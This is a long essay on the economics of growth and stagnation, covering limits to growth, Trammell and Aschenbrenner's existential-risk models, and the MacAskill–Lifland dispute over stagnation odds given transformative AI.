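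He also doubts that gains in one part of the economy add up to gains in the whole. A pizzeria might get more efficient as it makes more pizza, but eventually its customers want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't necessarily help it make those. Growth also requires people to want the output. People with plenty of cheap machine-made goods spend their money on human service instead, which is why baristas in Washington earn many times the average Indian wage for a job machines can already do.

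Hammond's own forecast relies on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that technology tends to improve by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. Major inventions occasionally raise that amount. In the United States this has happened only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread. Hammond expects AI to raise it again, with a speed-up that could be dramatic but would not last, and he struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year.

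Davidson had already answered some of this in 2021. His condition is an inequality that is met with a margin, so it doesn't require returns to be exactly 1. The expectation of permanent steady growth is more fragile, since most models produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value. He had also examined a model in which new firms and products absorb the gains from research, much as the hamburgers do. That model implies that output would become infinite if governments banned new firms, which he found hard to believe.

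On demand, he pointed out that some people may not prefer human workers. A single group without that preference could grow explosively and dominate world output. Countries competing for military power are also unlikely to let their spending on machines fall to nothing. This seems right about total output, but much of that output might be machines for making more machines, which would do little for anyone's standard of living.

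The best reply to Hammond's distrust of the models is that anyone who thinks economists don't understand why growth sped up in the past has no firm basis for ruling out another acceleration. That is a good argument against giving explosive growth a probability near zero, but it doesn't justify 30% over 10%, so Hammond's scepticism about the exact odds is reasonable.

He and Davidson are much closer on stagnation, because preventing it only requires growth to stay above 0.5%, not to reach 30%. If technology gains 1% of today's level every year, as in Philippon's account, its growth rate falls below 0.5% after a century, when technology is twice as good as today. If AI tripled the yearly gain, this would take 167 years, and technology would by then be six times as good as today. So even if Hammond is right, AI postpones stagnation by a couple of generations and leaves people much richer when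 it comes.

### No growth rate lasts

Hammond expects growth to end eventually at some "absurdly high" standard of living. MacAskill's calculation shows why such an end is very hard to avoid. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would multiply by 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86. The galaxy contains about 10^67 atoms, so the economy would have to produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

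Faster growth gets there sooner, because the time required depends on the logarithm of the growth rate's yearly multiple:

years = ln(10^86) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

| Growth a year | Years until output equals one present world economy per atom | Years until it equals 10^19 per atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30,900 | 39,700 |
| 2% | 7,800 | 10,000 |
| 3% | 5,200 | 6,700 |
| 30% | 590 | 755 |

Growth of 30% a year would use up in about 750 years what 2% growth would use up in 10,000. Even 750 years is generous, because most of the galaxy is thousands of light years away and nothing travels faster than light. Still, if a civilisation could reach only one in every 100,000 of the galaxy's atoms, 30% growth would hit the same limit just 44 years earlier.

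Output measures value rather than the amount of matter used, so people could raise the limit a great deal by finding better ways to use the same materials. A better song, for example, needs no more atoms than a worse one. But in this case every atom would have to provide ten billion billion times as much value as everything humanity now produces in a year. Hammond adds that people can take in only so much through their senses, which limits how much consumption can improve anyone's life. For growth to continue, both the value of each atom and someone's capacity to enjoy it would have to rise without limit.

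Karnofsky made the same kind of calculation in *This Can't Go On* (2021). He assumed fewer than 10^70 atoms in the galaxy and found that 2% growth would need more than one present-day world economy per atom after 8,200 years. He argued that growth of a few per cent a year is unusual, because humanity has known it for only a few centuries and it can last at most a few thousand more years, a short time in the history of a species. He thought it could end with growth slowing down, growth exploding or civilisation collapsing. By his arithmetic, an explosion would also be temporary, and unless it ended in collapse it would lead to stagnation at a much higher level of output.

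### How soon progress would end

The calculation sets an outer limit, and growth could end long before it. Longtermists often suppose that technical progress will be nearly complete soon after superintelligent AI arrives, because vast numbers of fast-thinking machines would quickly discover most of what can be discovered. The opposing argument is that a long-lived civilisation will do almost all of its thinking after that point, so if discoveries come from thinking, most of them should come later too.

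Both views can be right, because they are about different things. If β is 3, then after technology doubles ten more times, another doubling would take about a billion times as much research as a doubling takes today. A civilisation with a fixed number of AI researchers could keep making discoveries for millions of years, even though its growth rate fell close to zero within a century or two.

Davidson notes that output could also keep growing after technology stopped improving, because a fully automated economy could still build more machines, and do so quickly, until it ran short of materials or energy. He doubts that technology is near its ceiling, because the economy contains a huge number of essential tasks, and at least one of them should already have stopped overall progress if limits were close. Continued progress is some evidence against Benjamin Jones's worry about energy, but it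 occurred when technology was far less advanced than the level in dispute.

Growth therefore ends with or without AI, so avoiding stagnation this century only delays it. One difference is how rich people are when growth ends. In Charles Jones's Empty Planet, they finish 60% to 90% richer than they began, with few new ways to protect themselves. After an AI-driven boom, people might be thousands of times richer and have nearly every technology that physics allows.

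The other difference is whose values prevail at the end. New technology and new wealth have often undermined the people in power, and there will be less of both once growth is over. MacAskill used his calculation to suggest that a period of unusually fast progress may also be unusually influential, since it is more likely to produce the technologies that determine what comes after. Fast growth also leaves less time to argue about what the future should be. At 2% a year, people would have at most several thousand years before reaching the limit, and at 30%, several hundred.

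## Why a long stagnation might be dangerous (2020 to 2024)

Growth will end eventually, so the objection to stagnation must be that stopping early does damage that stopping later would not. MacAskill made this argument in chapter 7 of *What We Owe The Future*, drawing on research by Aschenbrenner. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 35% and described two harms it might cause. Civilisation might stall at a level of technology too dangerous to live with for centuries, and the people who eventually restarted growth might have worse values than people today.

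### Stalling at the wrong moment

If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have kept burning coal and oil, with no good replacement and no way to control the effect on the climate. Eventually the fuel would have run out, and a civilisation that depended on it might have collapsed. Several centuries of 1920s technology could have been ruinous, even though a few more years of it did little harm.

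The worry today is less about coal than about nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, which could help people make both vaccines and pathogens. If such technologies carry the same small chance of destroying civilisation every year, then

chance of surviving *n* years = (1 − yearly risk)^n

| Yearly risk | 200 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 37% | 0.005% |
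| 1% | 13% | 0.004% | effectively zero |

The middle row uses a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern adopted in his work on climate change. Nobody has measured this risk, though later writers have used the figure so often that it can look like a measurement. If the true figure is ten times lower, the chance of surviving a thousand years of stagnation is nine in ten.

In November 2022, a group of effective altruists assessing whether to promote population growth replied that some levels of technology would be safe to stall at. This is surely right, since a world that stalled in 1700 would have had no weapon capable of killing everyone. The group also admitted that nobody understands well how the risk depends on the level of technology.

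Their reply shows that stagnation is not always dangerous, but people don't get to choose the level of technology at which they stagnate. If a slowdown like the one in Jones's Empty Planet began now, people would live through it with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, and few new defences against either. A few years' difference in timing could also matter. If the cost of renewable energy had stopped falling in 2009, a move away from fossil fuels would have been much less likely.

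The same group pointed out that a society stuck with a dangerous technology could ban it. Governments have done something similar with human cloning, even though copying very talented people might have raised growth. A ban on fossil fuels in the 1920s would have been far harder, because almost the whole economy ran on them. Synthetic biology is closer to cloning, since most of the economy could manage without it.

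Stagnation makes a ban easier to enforce in one respect, because nobody is inventing cheaper ways to get round it. But the ban has to last as long as the stagnation. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it will last a century on average and almost certainly won't last a thousand years. A ban lasting that long would need institutions so stable that they would be a limited form of lock-in. Bans therefore work well against a stagnation of a century or two, but much less well against the very long stagnations that account for most of the expected loss.

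### Getting through the danger faster

Aschenbrenner (2020) built an economic model in *Existential risk and growth* to compare the dangers of stagnation with those of growth. He suggested that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In a popular version, *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, he concluded that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." The argument soon reached the progress studies movement through Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, where *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) called the essay "very useful".

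He later rebuilt the model with the economist Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a version that has no policy in it at all. Each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. Adding up the risk over all years gives the cumulative risk, and

chance of never suffering a catastrophe = e^(−cumulative risk)

Suppose civilisation has to pass through three stages of a century each before it becomes safe. The yearly risk is 0.05% in the first stage, 0.2% in the second and 0.05% in the third. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.3, so the chance of survival is 74%. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long in each stage and the chance rises to 86%. At the original pace, a thousand-year pause lowers the chance to 45% if it happens in the first stage and to 10% if it happens in the second.

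Faster progress brings the dangerous second stage forward, so yearly risk rises sooner, but in this version of the model it can't raise the total risk of catastrophe. If advanced technology eventually drives yearly risk towards zero, getting there sooner lowers the total, and if it never does, catastrophe is certain however fast progress is.

Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because even a tiny yearly risk eventually leads to one if it continues forever. To show the problem with going backwards, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Yearly risk might well be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

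That example describes a world that repeatedly goes through the same stretch of development, whereas a world that stayed as it was in 1924 would never reach the standoffs. A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually may also be very far off. If the yearly risk is one in a million, the average wait is a million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a civilisation stalled at a low enough level of technology could expect to last a very long time.

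A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. If the present risk is 0.01% a year and getting past the peak carries a cumulative hazard of 1, staying put gives a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years, while crossing gives only 37%. Over a million years, staying put gives almost no chance of survival, while crossing still gives 37%. Someone who expects civilisation to last six or seven hundred years, as Cowen half-jokingly did, should therefore worry much less about stagnation than a longtermist, at least as far as extinction is concerned.

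### Richer people buy more safety

Aschenbrenner argues that the risk can eventually fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for a lower chance of dying. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first, but being alive to enjoy both is worth more than being alive to enjoy one.

The strength of this effect depends on θ (theta), the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If θ is 1, doubling people's consumption halves the value they get from an extra dollar. If θ is 1.5, doubling it cuts that value by about 65%.

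In the 2024 model, society chooses what fraction *x* of its possible consumption to enjoy. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending money on protection or by banning profitable but risky activities. Two equations describe the choice:

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = k × A^p × x^q

*A* is the level of technology and *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how strongly technology raises risk, and *q* measures how strongly restraint lowers it. While people are poor, they set *x* at 1 and accept whatever risks technology brings. Once they are rich enough, they start to cut *x*, and eventually risk falls even though technology keeps getting more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in yearly risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution.

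They illustrate it with θ = 1.5, p = 1, q = 2 and technology growing at 2% a year. Yearly risk is about 0.1% today and keeps rising for roughly 25 more years, to a little under 0.2%. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises this by about 0.7 percentage points.

The same numbers imply that if the world stagnated for a century at today's risk and then resumed the same path, its chance of survival would drop from about 65% to 59%. After a thousand years of stagnation, it would be about 24%.

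In this safe future, people give up more and more consumption for safety, so their consumption grows by only 0.8% a year in the long run, although technology still grows by 2%. That is not far above the 0.5% threshold for stagnation. Their protection comes from the technology and the wealth they spend on safety instead of consuming, so growth in living standards is a poor guide to whether a society is getting safer.

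With these values, risk falls fast enough for long-run survival only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. In the semi-endogenous models, a fixed number of researchers makes technology grow only roughly as the cube root of time if research gets harder at the rate estimated for the US economy. In this model, a population of constant size would therefore be certain to meet catastrophe eventually, even though its technology would keep improving forever.

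### What could break the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on θ being above 1. Otherwise even the best policy leaves too much risk for long-run survival. Most estimates, from asset prices and from how much people choose to work, put θ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that *q* is larger than *p*, so that society can reduce risk by holding consumption steady and devoting every gain in technology to safety. If it can't, it can stay safe only by letting consumption shrink towards zero.

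Much less evidence supports this second assumption. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the original model, calls the model's equation for risk "a vast simplification" with little empirical evidence behind it. Yet this equation largely determines whether humanity can survive at all in the model, even if everyone coordinates perfectly.

An early draft shows how much. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divided the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods and a sector that makes safety goods, each with its own workers and scientists. Risk depends on the totals:

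yearly risk = k × (total consumption)^m ÷ (total safety)^n

If *m* is larger than *n*, a bigger economy is more dangerous unless it shifts resources towards safety. If *m* is larger by too much, no shift is enough. The limit depends on how much richer people get when there are more researchers, which is the quantity that Jones calls γ. Catastrophe becomes inevitable if

(m − n) / n > γ

Aschenbrenner illustrates his model with m = 0.4 and n = 0.3, so the left side is a third. He took γ to lie between a half and 2, which is entirely above a third, though he noted that the work of Bloom and colleagues suggested a value near the low end. Jones's later decomposition of American growth uses a γ of about a third. With γ at a third, the illustration is exactly on the boundary, where long-run survival is already impossible. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore makes stagnation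 likely and also weakens the hope that growth would have made people safe.

In the draft's main simulation, doubling population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years raises the chance of long-run survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. Both models start from a yearly risk of about 0.1% today, yet one puts humanity's chance of survival at 19% and the other at 65%, so neither number deserves much trust. The direction of the effect is more interesting, but it also depends on whether the extra growth lasts. If a slump follows a boom and cancels it, the chance of survival falls by 0.17 percentage points. A slump followed by a complete catch-up raises it, so in this model a stagnation that people later made up for in full would do no harm and might do a little good.

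No one could check any of this by observation, because faster growth raises yearly risk for a very long time. Aschenbrenner concedes that an observer hundreds of years later would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous.

The assumption most at odds with the real world is that society chooses the best policy. Protection against extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Aschenbrenner replies that good institutions would at least aim for the best policy, and that the public's impatience would limit even perfect ones. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the draft, a commenter called Carl raises the harder problem that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear doesn't fade as they get richer. The United States is several times richer than it was in 1950 and still keeps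 thousands of nuclear warheads, which supports his point.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the shift towards safety may never happen if the values of transformative AI become locked in before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk.

Progress also has to be balanced, because a faster economy would be safer only if defences sped up with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on the same schedule regardless of how fast the economy grows, so speeding up everything else raises the total risk without limit. Longtermists who want to advance protective technologies and delay dangerous ones can therefore accept the model and still object to faster growth across the board.

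### When the danger lies in inventing things

In the models so far, danger comes from technologies that already exist, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. But it might come from inventing new ones, as when researchers run an experiment without knowing what it will do. If this transition risk were the only risk, the safest choice would be to stop technological development completely.

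If each of a hundred experiments has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation, the chance of surviving all of them is about 37%, whether they take a decade or a millennium. Speed makes no difference unless running experiments close together makes each one more or less dangerous. Haste might lead to mistakes, but a single programme that monitors wastewater for new diseases can guard against many biological experiments at once. Every laboratory still needs its own safety equipment, however.

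The real world presumably has both kinds of risk, and a short calculation shows how they trade off. Let *s* be the yearly risk from existing technology, and suppose the yearly risk from new inventions is c × g², where *g* is the growth rate and *c* is a constant. A given advance in technology takes a time proportional to 1/g, so the risk of making that advance is proportional to

s/g + c × g

The first term is the danger of going slowly and the second is the danger of going fast. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at g = √(s/c).

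This growth rate is positive whenever *s* is. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) likewise find that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. They criticise models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes their more exact statement that the safest rate stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all".

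But a positive rate can still be very low. If new inventions at 2% growth create as much yearly risk as existing technology does, then 2% is the safest rate in this calculation. If they create sixteen times as much, the safest rate is 0.5%, which is the threshold for stagnation. Nobody knows the ratio. Someone who thinks that engineered pandemics or future AI are far more dangerous than anything that exists now could accept all the mathematics and still prefer an economy that barely grows.

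### Growth compared with direct safety work

The effective altruists who assessed population growth in 2022 accepted that growth might reduce risk through the mechanism in Aschenbrenner's model, but they argued that there were cheaper ways to reduce it, such as funding safety research directly or persuading influential people to care more about the future.

The models give them considerable support. A ten-year leap in technology lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011, and a programme that halved a yearly risk of 0.1% would achieve the same in 22 years. The leap means making the whole world economy about 22% more productive. By comparison, Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending only about $100 million a year, around a millionth of its output, specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure misses a lot, including consumption that people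 give up because of regulation, but even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, there would be plenty of room to spend more.

Greater patience also raises concern for safety. Aschenbrenner calculates that, with θ at 1.5, doubling everyone's consumption raises this concern about as much as lowering the rate at which people discount the future from 2% to 1.4% a year. At 2% growth, consumption takes 35 years to double. It is unclear whether anyone could make people that much more patient, but a campaign would only need to persuade those who decide on safety policy.

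*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar judgement after comparing Aschenbrenner's model with an earlier one by Jones. It concludes that faster growth can be worth its dangers if it shortens the time people spend at risk, but that, other things being equal, safety deserves more weight than growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't really disagree, since they warn against reading their paper as a case against regulating risky technology and support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress.

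So the 2022 reply is good advice about where to spend the next dollar, but a stagnation could still be dangerous. Safety work would have to continue for as long as the stagnation lasted, and a society that was not getting richer would have no growing surplus to pay for that work.

### Worse values afterwards

MacAskill argues that stagnation could also do harm even if everyone survives. The values people hold when growth resumes may differ from today's, and he thinks they are more likely to be worse than better. He relies on the economist Benjamin Friedman, who argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards tend to make societies more tolerant and more democratic. In Friedman's account, people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with their neighbours. When nearly everyone is better off than before, they worry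 less about others catching up. When incomes stall, one person's gain looks like another's loss, and people become more hostile to immigrants and minorities.

Friedman's evidence comes mostly from the modern history of a few rich countries. He acknowledges that the Great Depression in the United States was an important exception, because it led to the New Deal, which made the country more generous in many ways. Moral progress can also begin without fast growth. The British campaign against the slave trade started in the 1780s, when income per person was growing by a fraction of a percent a year on most estimates. And none of Friedman's cases is a stagnation lasting centuries, during which people might stop expecting to be better off than their parents.

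Another argument for the same conclusion doesn't depend on Friedman. If people today have unusually good values by historical standards, several centuries of more or less random drift would probably bring those values closer to the historical average, which included acceptance of slavery and hereditary rule. This is plausible, but every generation tends to think its own values are unusually good.

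If growth makes people tolerant, its return after a stagnation should make them tolerant again. The damage to their values would last only if something locked those values in before growth could improve them. A government might do this, or people might build advanced AI towards the end of a long stagnation and give it the outlook of a suspicious and unequal society.

The 2022 group suggested that anyone worried about this could try to gain influence over a stagnant world in advance, or to lock in some good values before it began. Locking in values might protect the best of present values, but it would also preserve their mistakes. The suggestion also treats the worst harm of stagnation as a lock-in problem.

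## How likely stagnation is if AI may come first (the dispute of 2022)

In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35%. He gave 30% to growth that keeps speeding up, perhaps because of AI, 25% to growth continuing at 2% to 4% a year, and 10% to a catastrophe that kills billions. He warned that these figures were extremely uncertain and that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out. He also put the chance of values lock-in at more than 10% this century, and more than 80% at some point if civilisation lasts long enough.

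Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the book in September 2022, put the chance of stagnation this century at 5%. He thought AI would probably arrive before growth faded. Even without AI, he thought stagnation was less likely than MacAskill did, and he expected any stagnation to be shorter. He concluded that MacAskill had overestimated the extinction risk from stagnation about tenfold.

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

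MacAskill gave no figure for transformative AI, so Lifland inferred one of 33%. He added the 30% for accelerating growth to the 3% that MacAskill gave to a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what people want. Lifland's own figure for transformative AI was 80% by 2100, provided no catastrophe came first.

If AI always prevents stagnation, the general formula for its probability reduces to

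P(stagnation) = P(no AI) × P(stagnation given no AI)

For MacAskill, 35% ÷ 67% gives a 52% chance of stagnation in a century without transformative AI. For Lifland, 5% ÷ 20% gives 25%.

| | MacAskill | Lifland | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI by 2100 | 67% | 20% | 3.4 |
| Stagnation if there is no such AI | 52% | 25% | 2.1 |
| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% | 7 |
| Expected length of a stagnation | over 1,000 years | 600 years | about 1.5, by Lifland's count |

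The factors of 7 and 1.5 multiply to about ten. AI timelines account for a factor of 3.4, which is roughly half of this on a logarithmic scale, since 3.4 is close to the square root of ten. Someone who accepted Lifland's forecast of AI but agreed with MacAskill about everything else would put the chance of stagnation at about 10%, twice Lifland's figure.

In early drafts, Lifland put the gap at 25 times. He reduced it after deciding he had understated the book's evidence on falling research productivity and on how long a stagnation could last. The comparison changed so much during editing that it is only a rough guide.

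The 33% is also open to question. Elsewhere in the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill says the evidence makes AGI plausible fairly soon, with perhaps a 50% chance by 2050. He cites estimates for this century from about 20% to 90%, and argues only that nobody should be very confident of AGI by 2100. He also writes that "if we had AGI, we wouldn't be stagnating," so if he put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, his 35% for stagnation would require growth to fade in 70% of the futures without AGI.

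Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of stagnation. MacAskill's 35% covers futures in which world GDP grows somewhat more slowly than 2% to 4% a year, "tending towards stagnation", so a century of 1% growth might count. The effective altruists who assessed population growth in 2022 counted only growth of less than 0.5% a year per person, and thought 5% to 20% was a more reasonable range.

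### The forecasts of AI

Lifland based his 80% partly on a report that estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. The report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100 even in one of its most demanding cases, where developers have to match the computation done by all animals in evolutionary history. Lifland treated that 50% as a soft lower bound. He added that AI was already speeding up AI research a little and that eighty years is a long time to refine methods that looked promising in 2022. He said his estimate could end up between 60% and 90% after more thought. With a 25% chance of stagnation in the remaining futures, the overall chance of stagnation would be between 2.5% and 10%.

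Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that Lifland helped to found, arrived at nearly the same figure. Eleven of its forecasters together gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. Individual answers ranged from 45% to 99.5%. Lifland combined them by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds. For example, forecasts of 50% and 90% are odds of 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, and their geometric mean is 3 to 1, or 75%.

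Five of the group's members, including Lifland, also estimated the chance of stagnation. Their combined estimate was 5%, and their individual estimates ranged from 1% to 10%, all far below MacAskill's.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters had good records on questions that resolve within a few years, but forecasting growth over a century is a different task. They had also discussed AI together, and Samotsvety published the AI forecasts without the reasoning behind them. The five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining gave transformative AI 86%, slightly more than the full group, so the group's ties to a movement already concerned about AI don't seem to explain its high forecast.

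### Would growth fade without AI?

MacAskill's 52% comes from research getting harder while the population shrinks. He preferred a projection in which world population peaks soon after mid-century and falls substantially by 2100.

MacAskill estimated that research effort had grown at least 500-fold since 1800. Roughly fifteen times as many people lived in countries rich enough to contribute, and the share of them doing research had risen about thirtyfold. But technology in the leading economies was improving no faster than it had in early industrial England, where productivity grew by about 1.7% a year. So each unit of research effort achieved about a five-hundredth as much proportional progress as in 1800.

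Lifland accepted the estimate of research effort but doubted the estimate of progress. Many of the most talented people now write software, and official statistics barely count the benefits of free services such as search engines. Newer discoveries may also take decades to affect GDP. He thought it plausible that the true rate of progress had risen five- to fiftyfold since 1800. Even a fivefold rise would mean progress of 8.5% a year, enough to make technology nearly eight times better in 25 years. It is hard to believe that statisticians have missed that much.

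MacAskill had also prepared a reply. Economists who tried to count the value of free online services found that it explained only a small part of the slowdown, and earlier statistics missed at least as much, including the full value of running water, electric light and the telephone. Lifland was not convinced, but it seems right that a measurement error can't explain a slowdown unless the error has grown.

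He also argued that research gets harder within one approach until a new one, such as deep learning, makes discoveries easier again. This does happen, but the economy-wide figures already include every such shift since the 1930s, and research productivity still fell. New approaches would have to come more often, or matter more, to change the trend.

#### Cloning and genetic enhancement

Lifland thought that governments facing stagnation would turn to technologies they now avoid, especially human cloning and genetic enhancement. Any country that produced many more gifted researchers could become a world power, so at least a few would probably try. MacAskill also discussed cloning and quoted Mu-Ming Poo, who helped clone macaque monkeys, as saying in 2018 that there was technically no barrier to cloning people.

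Such a programme might keep stagnation from starting this century, but like any one-off boost to research, it would not delay stagnation for long. Suppose growth has fallen to 0.5% a year, with β = 3 and λ = 1. Doubling research effort would keep growth above 0.5% for about 33 years. A tenfold increase would keep it there for 60 years, and no single increase, however large, could do so for more than 67. To hold growth at 0.5% permanently, research effort would have to rise by about 56% every 30-year generation. Genetic enhancement would have to keep improving at that pace, and each new cohort would need two or three decades to grow up and train.

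The untapped research talent in China, India and elsewhere is a simpler reason to doubt the 52%. Lifland's 25% therefore looks more accurate for stagnation in the strict sense, beginning this century, though MacAskill's figure is easier to defend if stagnation includes any growth slower than today's.

### When AI doesn't put a ceiling on stagnation

Lifland said that his 80% probability of transformative AI limited the probability of stagnation to at most 20%. This is true only if AI would arrive before stagnation began and would prevent it.

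MacAskill and Lifland both assumed that growth would continue once such AI existed. A 5% chance of stagnation even with AI would add 4 percentage points (80% × 5%) to Lifland's estimate, nearly doubling it, but less than 2 points to MacAskill's. The more confident people are that AI is coming, the more their estimate of stagnation depends on how AI would affect growth.

Stagnation could also begin before AGI arrives. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years and a 73% chance by 2100, this time without setting catastrophes aside. Linear interpolation between those figures gives about a 55% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2060. If growth without AGI would fade by then, the world would more likely than not stagnate, and in about half of those cases AGI would arrive before the end of the century. Stagnation would then last only decades and do little of the damage that MacAskill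 feared, but it would still count as stagnation this century.

Early stagnation could also delay AI, so the two chances are not independent. Suppose the chance of early stagnation is 25%, and AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 if stagnation happens and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of AI by 2100 is still 80%, as Lifland expected. But the chance of stagnation without AI is 12.5%, compared with his 5%, because early stagnation is more likely in futures where AI doesn't arrive.

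#### Hanson's deadline

The economist Robin Hanson analyzed a version of this problem in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. When population falls, the economy eventually shrinks, and innovation nearly stops until fertility recovers, perhaps many centuries later. Cheap human-level AI could prevent this by replacing the missing people, but only if it is invented before innovation nearly stops, so he asks how much innovation the world has left before then.

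He simplifies by letting the economy grow at its usual rate until a peak and then shrink at a steady rate for ever. If it doubles every *D* years while growing, then in *T* years it produces

(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

times its starting annual output. If it halves every *H* years while shrinking, it produces a total of H / ln 2 times its annual output at the peak, even over an infinite future. Setting the two equal shows how many years of ordinary growth would yield as much as the whole decline:

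T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. Hanson uses population as a stand-in for the economy once it starts shrinking. If women have 1.48 children on average, population halves every 60 years, and *T*, the innovation left after the peak, is about 43 years' worth. He expects the peak in about thirty years, so the world has roughly 73 years' worth of innovation left.

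| Children per woman | Years for population to halve | Years' worth of innovation left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 | 92 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 73 |
| 1.05 | 30 | 58 |

The date when population peaks matters at least as much as fertility afterwards. If the economy kept growing at its usual rate until the 2080s, when the United Nations expects the peak, the figure in the middle row would rise to just over a hundred years.

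These are years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace of growth, and once the decline begins, each one takes longer than a calendar year. In the middle case, the world has had only 58 years' worth after 90 calendar years, and the remaining 15 are spread over all the time after that.

This gives a way to estimate how much decline might delay AI. Hanson places the end of his 73 years at about 2097, which implies a start near 2024. By 2100, his shrinking economy would have produced about 55 years' worth of innovation, which a growing economy would produce before 2080. On the straight line through Samotsvety's forecasts, the chance of AGI by that earlier date is just under 60%, compared with 73% by 2100. If the forecasters already allowed for slower growth, as they may have, this estimate counts it twice. If they did not, the chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100 rises from 27% to just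 over 40%.

Hanson thinks human-level AI will be hard to achieve by his deadline, and he warns that deliberately slowing AI would make it harder. His formula alone doesn't support that pessimism, because it estimates how much innovation is left but not how much AI needs. Someone who expects AI after 30 years' worth of innovation can accept his arithmetic and still think stagnation unlikely.

He also counts innovation as a single stock. But AI could take a growing share of research even while the economy shrank, especially if firms saw it as a replacement for missing workers, and AI would then arrive after fewer years' worth of general innovation. On the other hand, as Hanson points out, his sudden switch from growth to decline probably makes the total too high, because a real economy would slow down before its peak.

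A reader of *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* objected that, historically, innovation had enabled population growth more than the reverse, and that better institutions could produce more innovation from a much smaller population. Hanson had already noted that firms and governments had long tried to promote innovation, without much success. Innovation and population growth can each support the other, and better institutions might delay stagnation, but they would have to keep improving to offset a population that kept falling.

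### How long a stagnation would last

MacAskill's estimate of how long stagnation would last depends on the small chance that it lasts a very long time. In his example, a 90% chance of a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of ten thousand years give an expected length of about 1,180 years. Lifland put the chance of ten thousand years or more at less than 2%, and the expected length at 600 years.

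A stagnation ends if even one country restarts technical progress. If the world has many societies whose cultures keep changing, one of them will probably do so eventually. But MacAskill worried that the world is becoming a single culture. Modern secular culture has already drawn some high-fertility religious groups towards its habits, and a world government could be hostile to science everywhere.

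Cultural diversity can greatly shorten stagnation. If each of twenty independent cultures has a one in 10,000 chance of restarting growth in any year, the world waits about 500 years on average, compared with 10,000 years if they merge into a single culture with that same chance.

Lifland agreed that cultures were becoming more alike but thought they still differed a great deal. For stagnation to last as long as in MacAskill's long case, the world would also have to stay uniform for thousands of years, which Lifland gave less than a 5% chance. A stagnant world would have weaker tools for enforcing uniformity than one with advanced AI. MacAskill accepted part of this in *What We Owe The Future*, where he wrote that without AGI to make values permanent, culture would keep changing over thousands of years until some society restarted growth.

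He also thought a falling population would make escape harder, because a small society would need exceptional institutions to produce many new ideas. A country that began to rebuild its population might wait hundreds of years before the extra ideas made it richer. That reward would be too distant to motivate anyone, so people would need another reason to grow the population, such as religion. Lifland replied that this was partly the same worry as before, since a diverse world would probably contain some group that kept having large families.

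He found a third possibility the most plausible, in which repeated catastrophes set civilisation back. But in that case, preventing catastrophes or building refuges would do more good than supporting research, and most definitions of stagnation exclude such a world.

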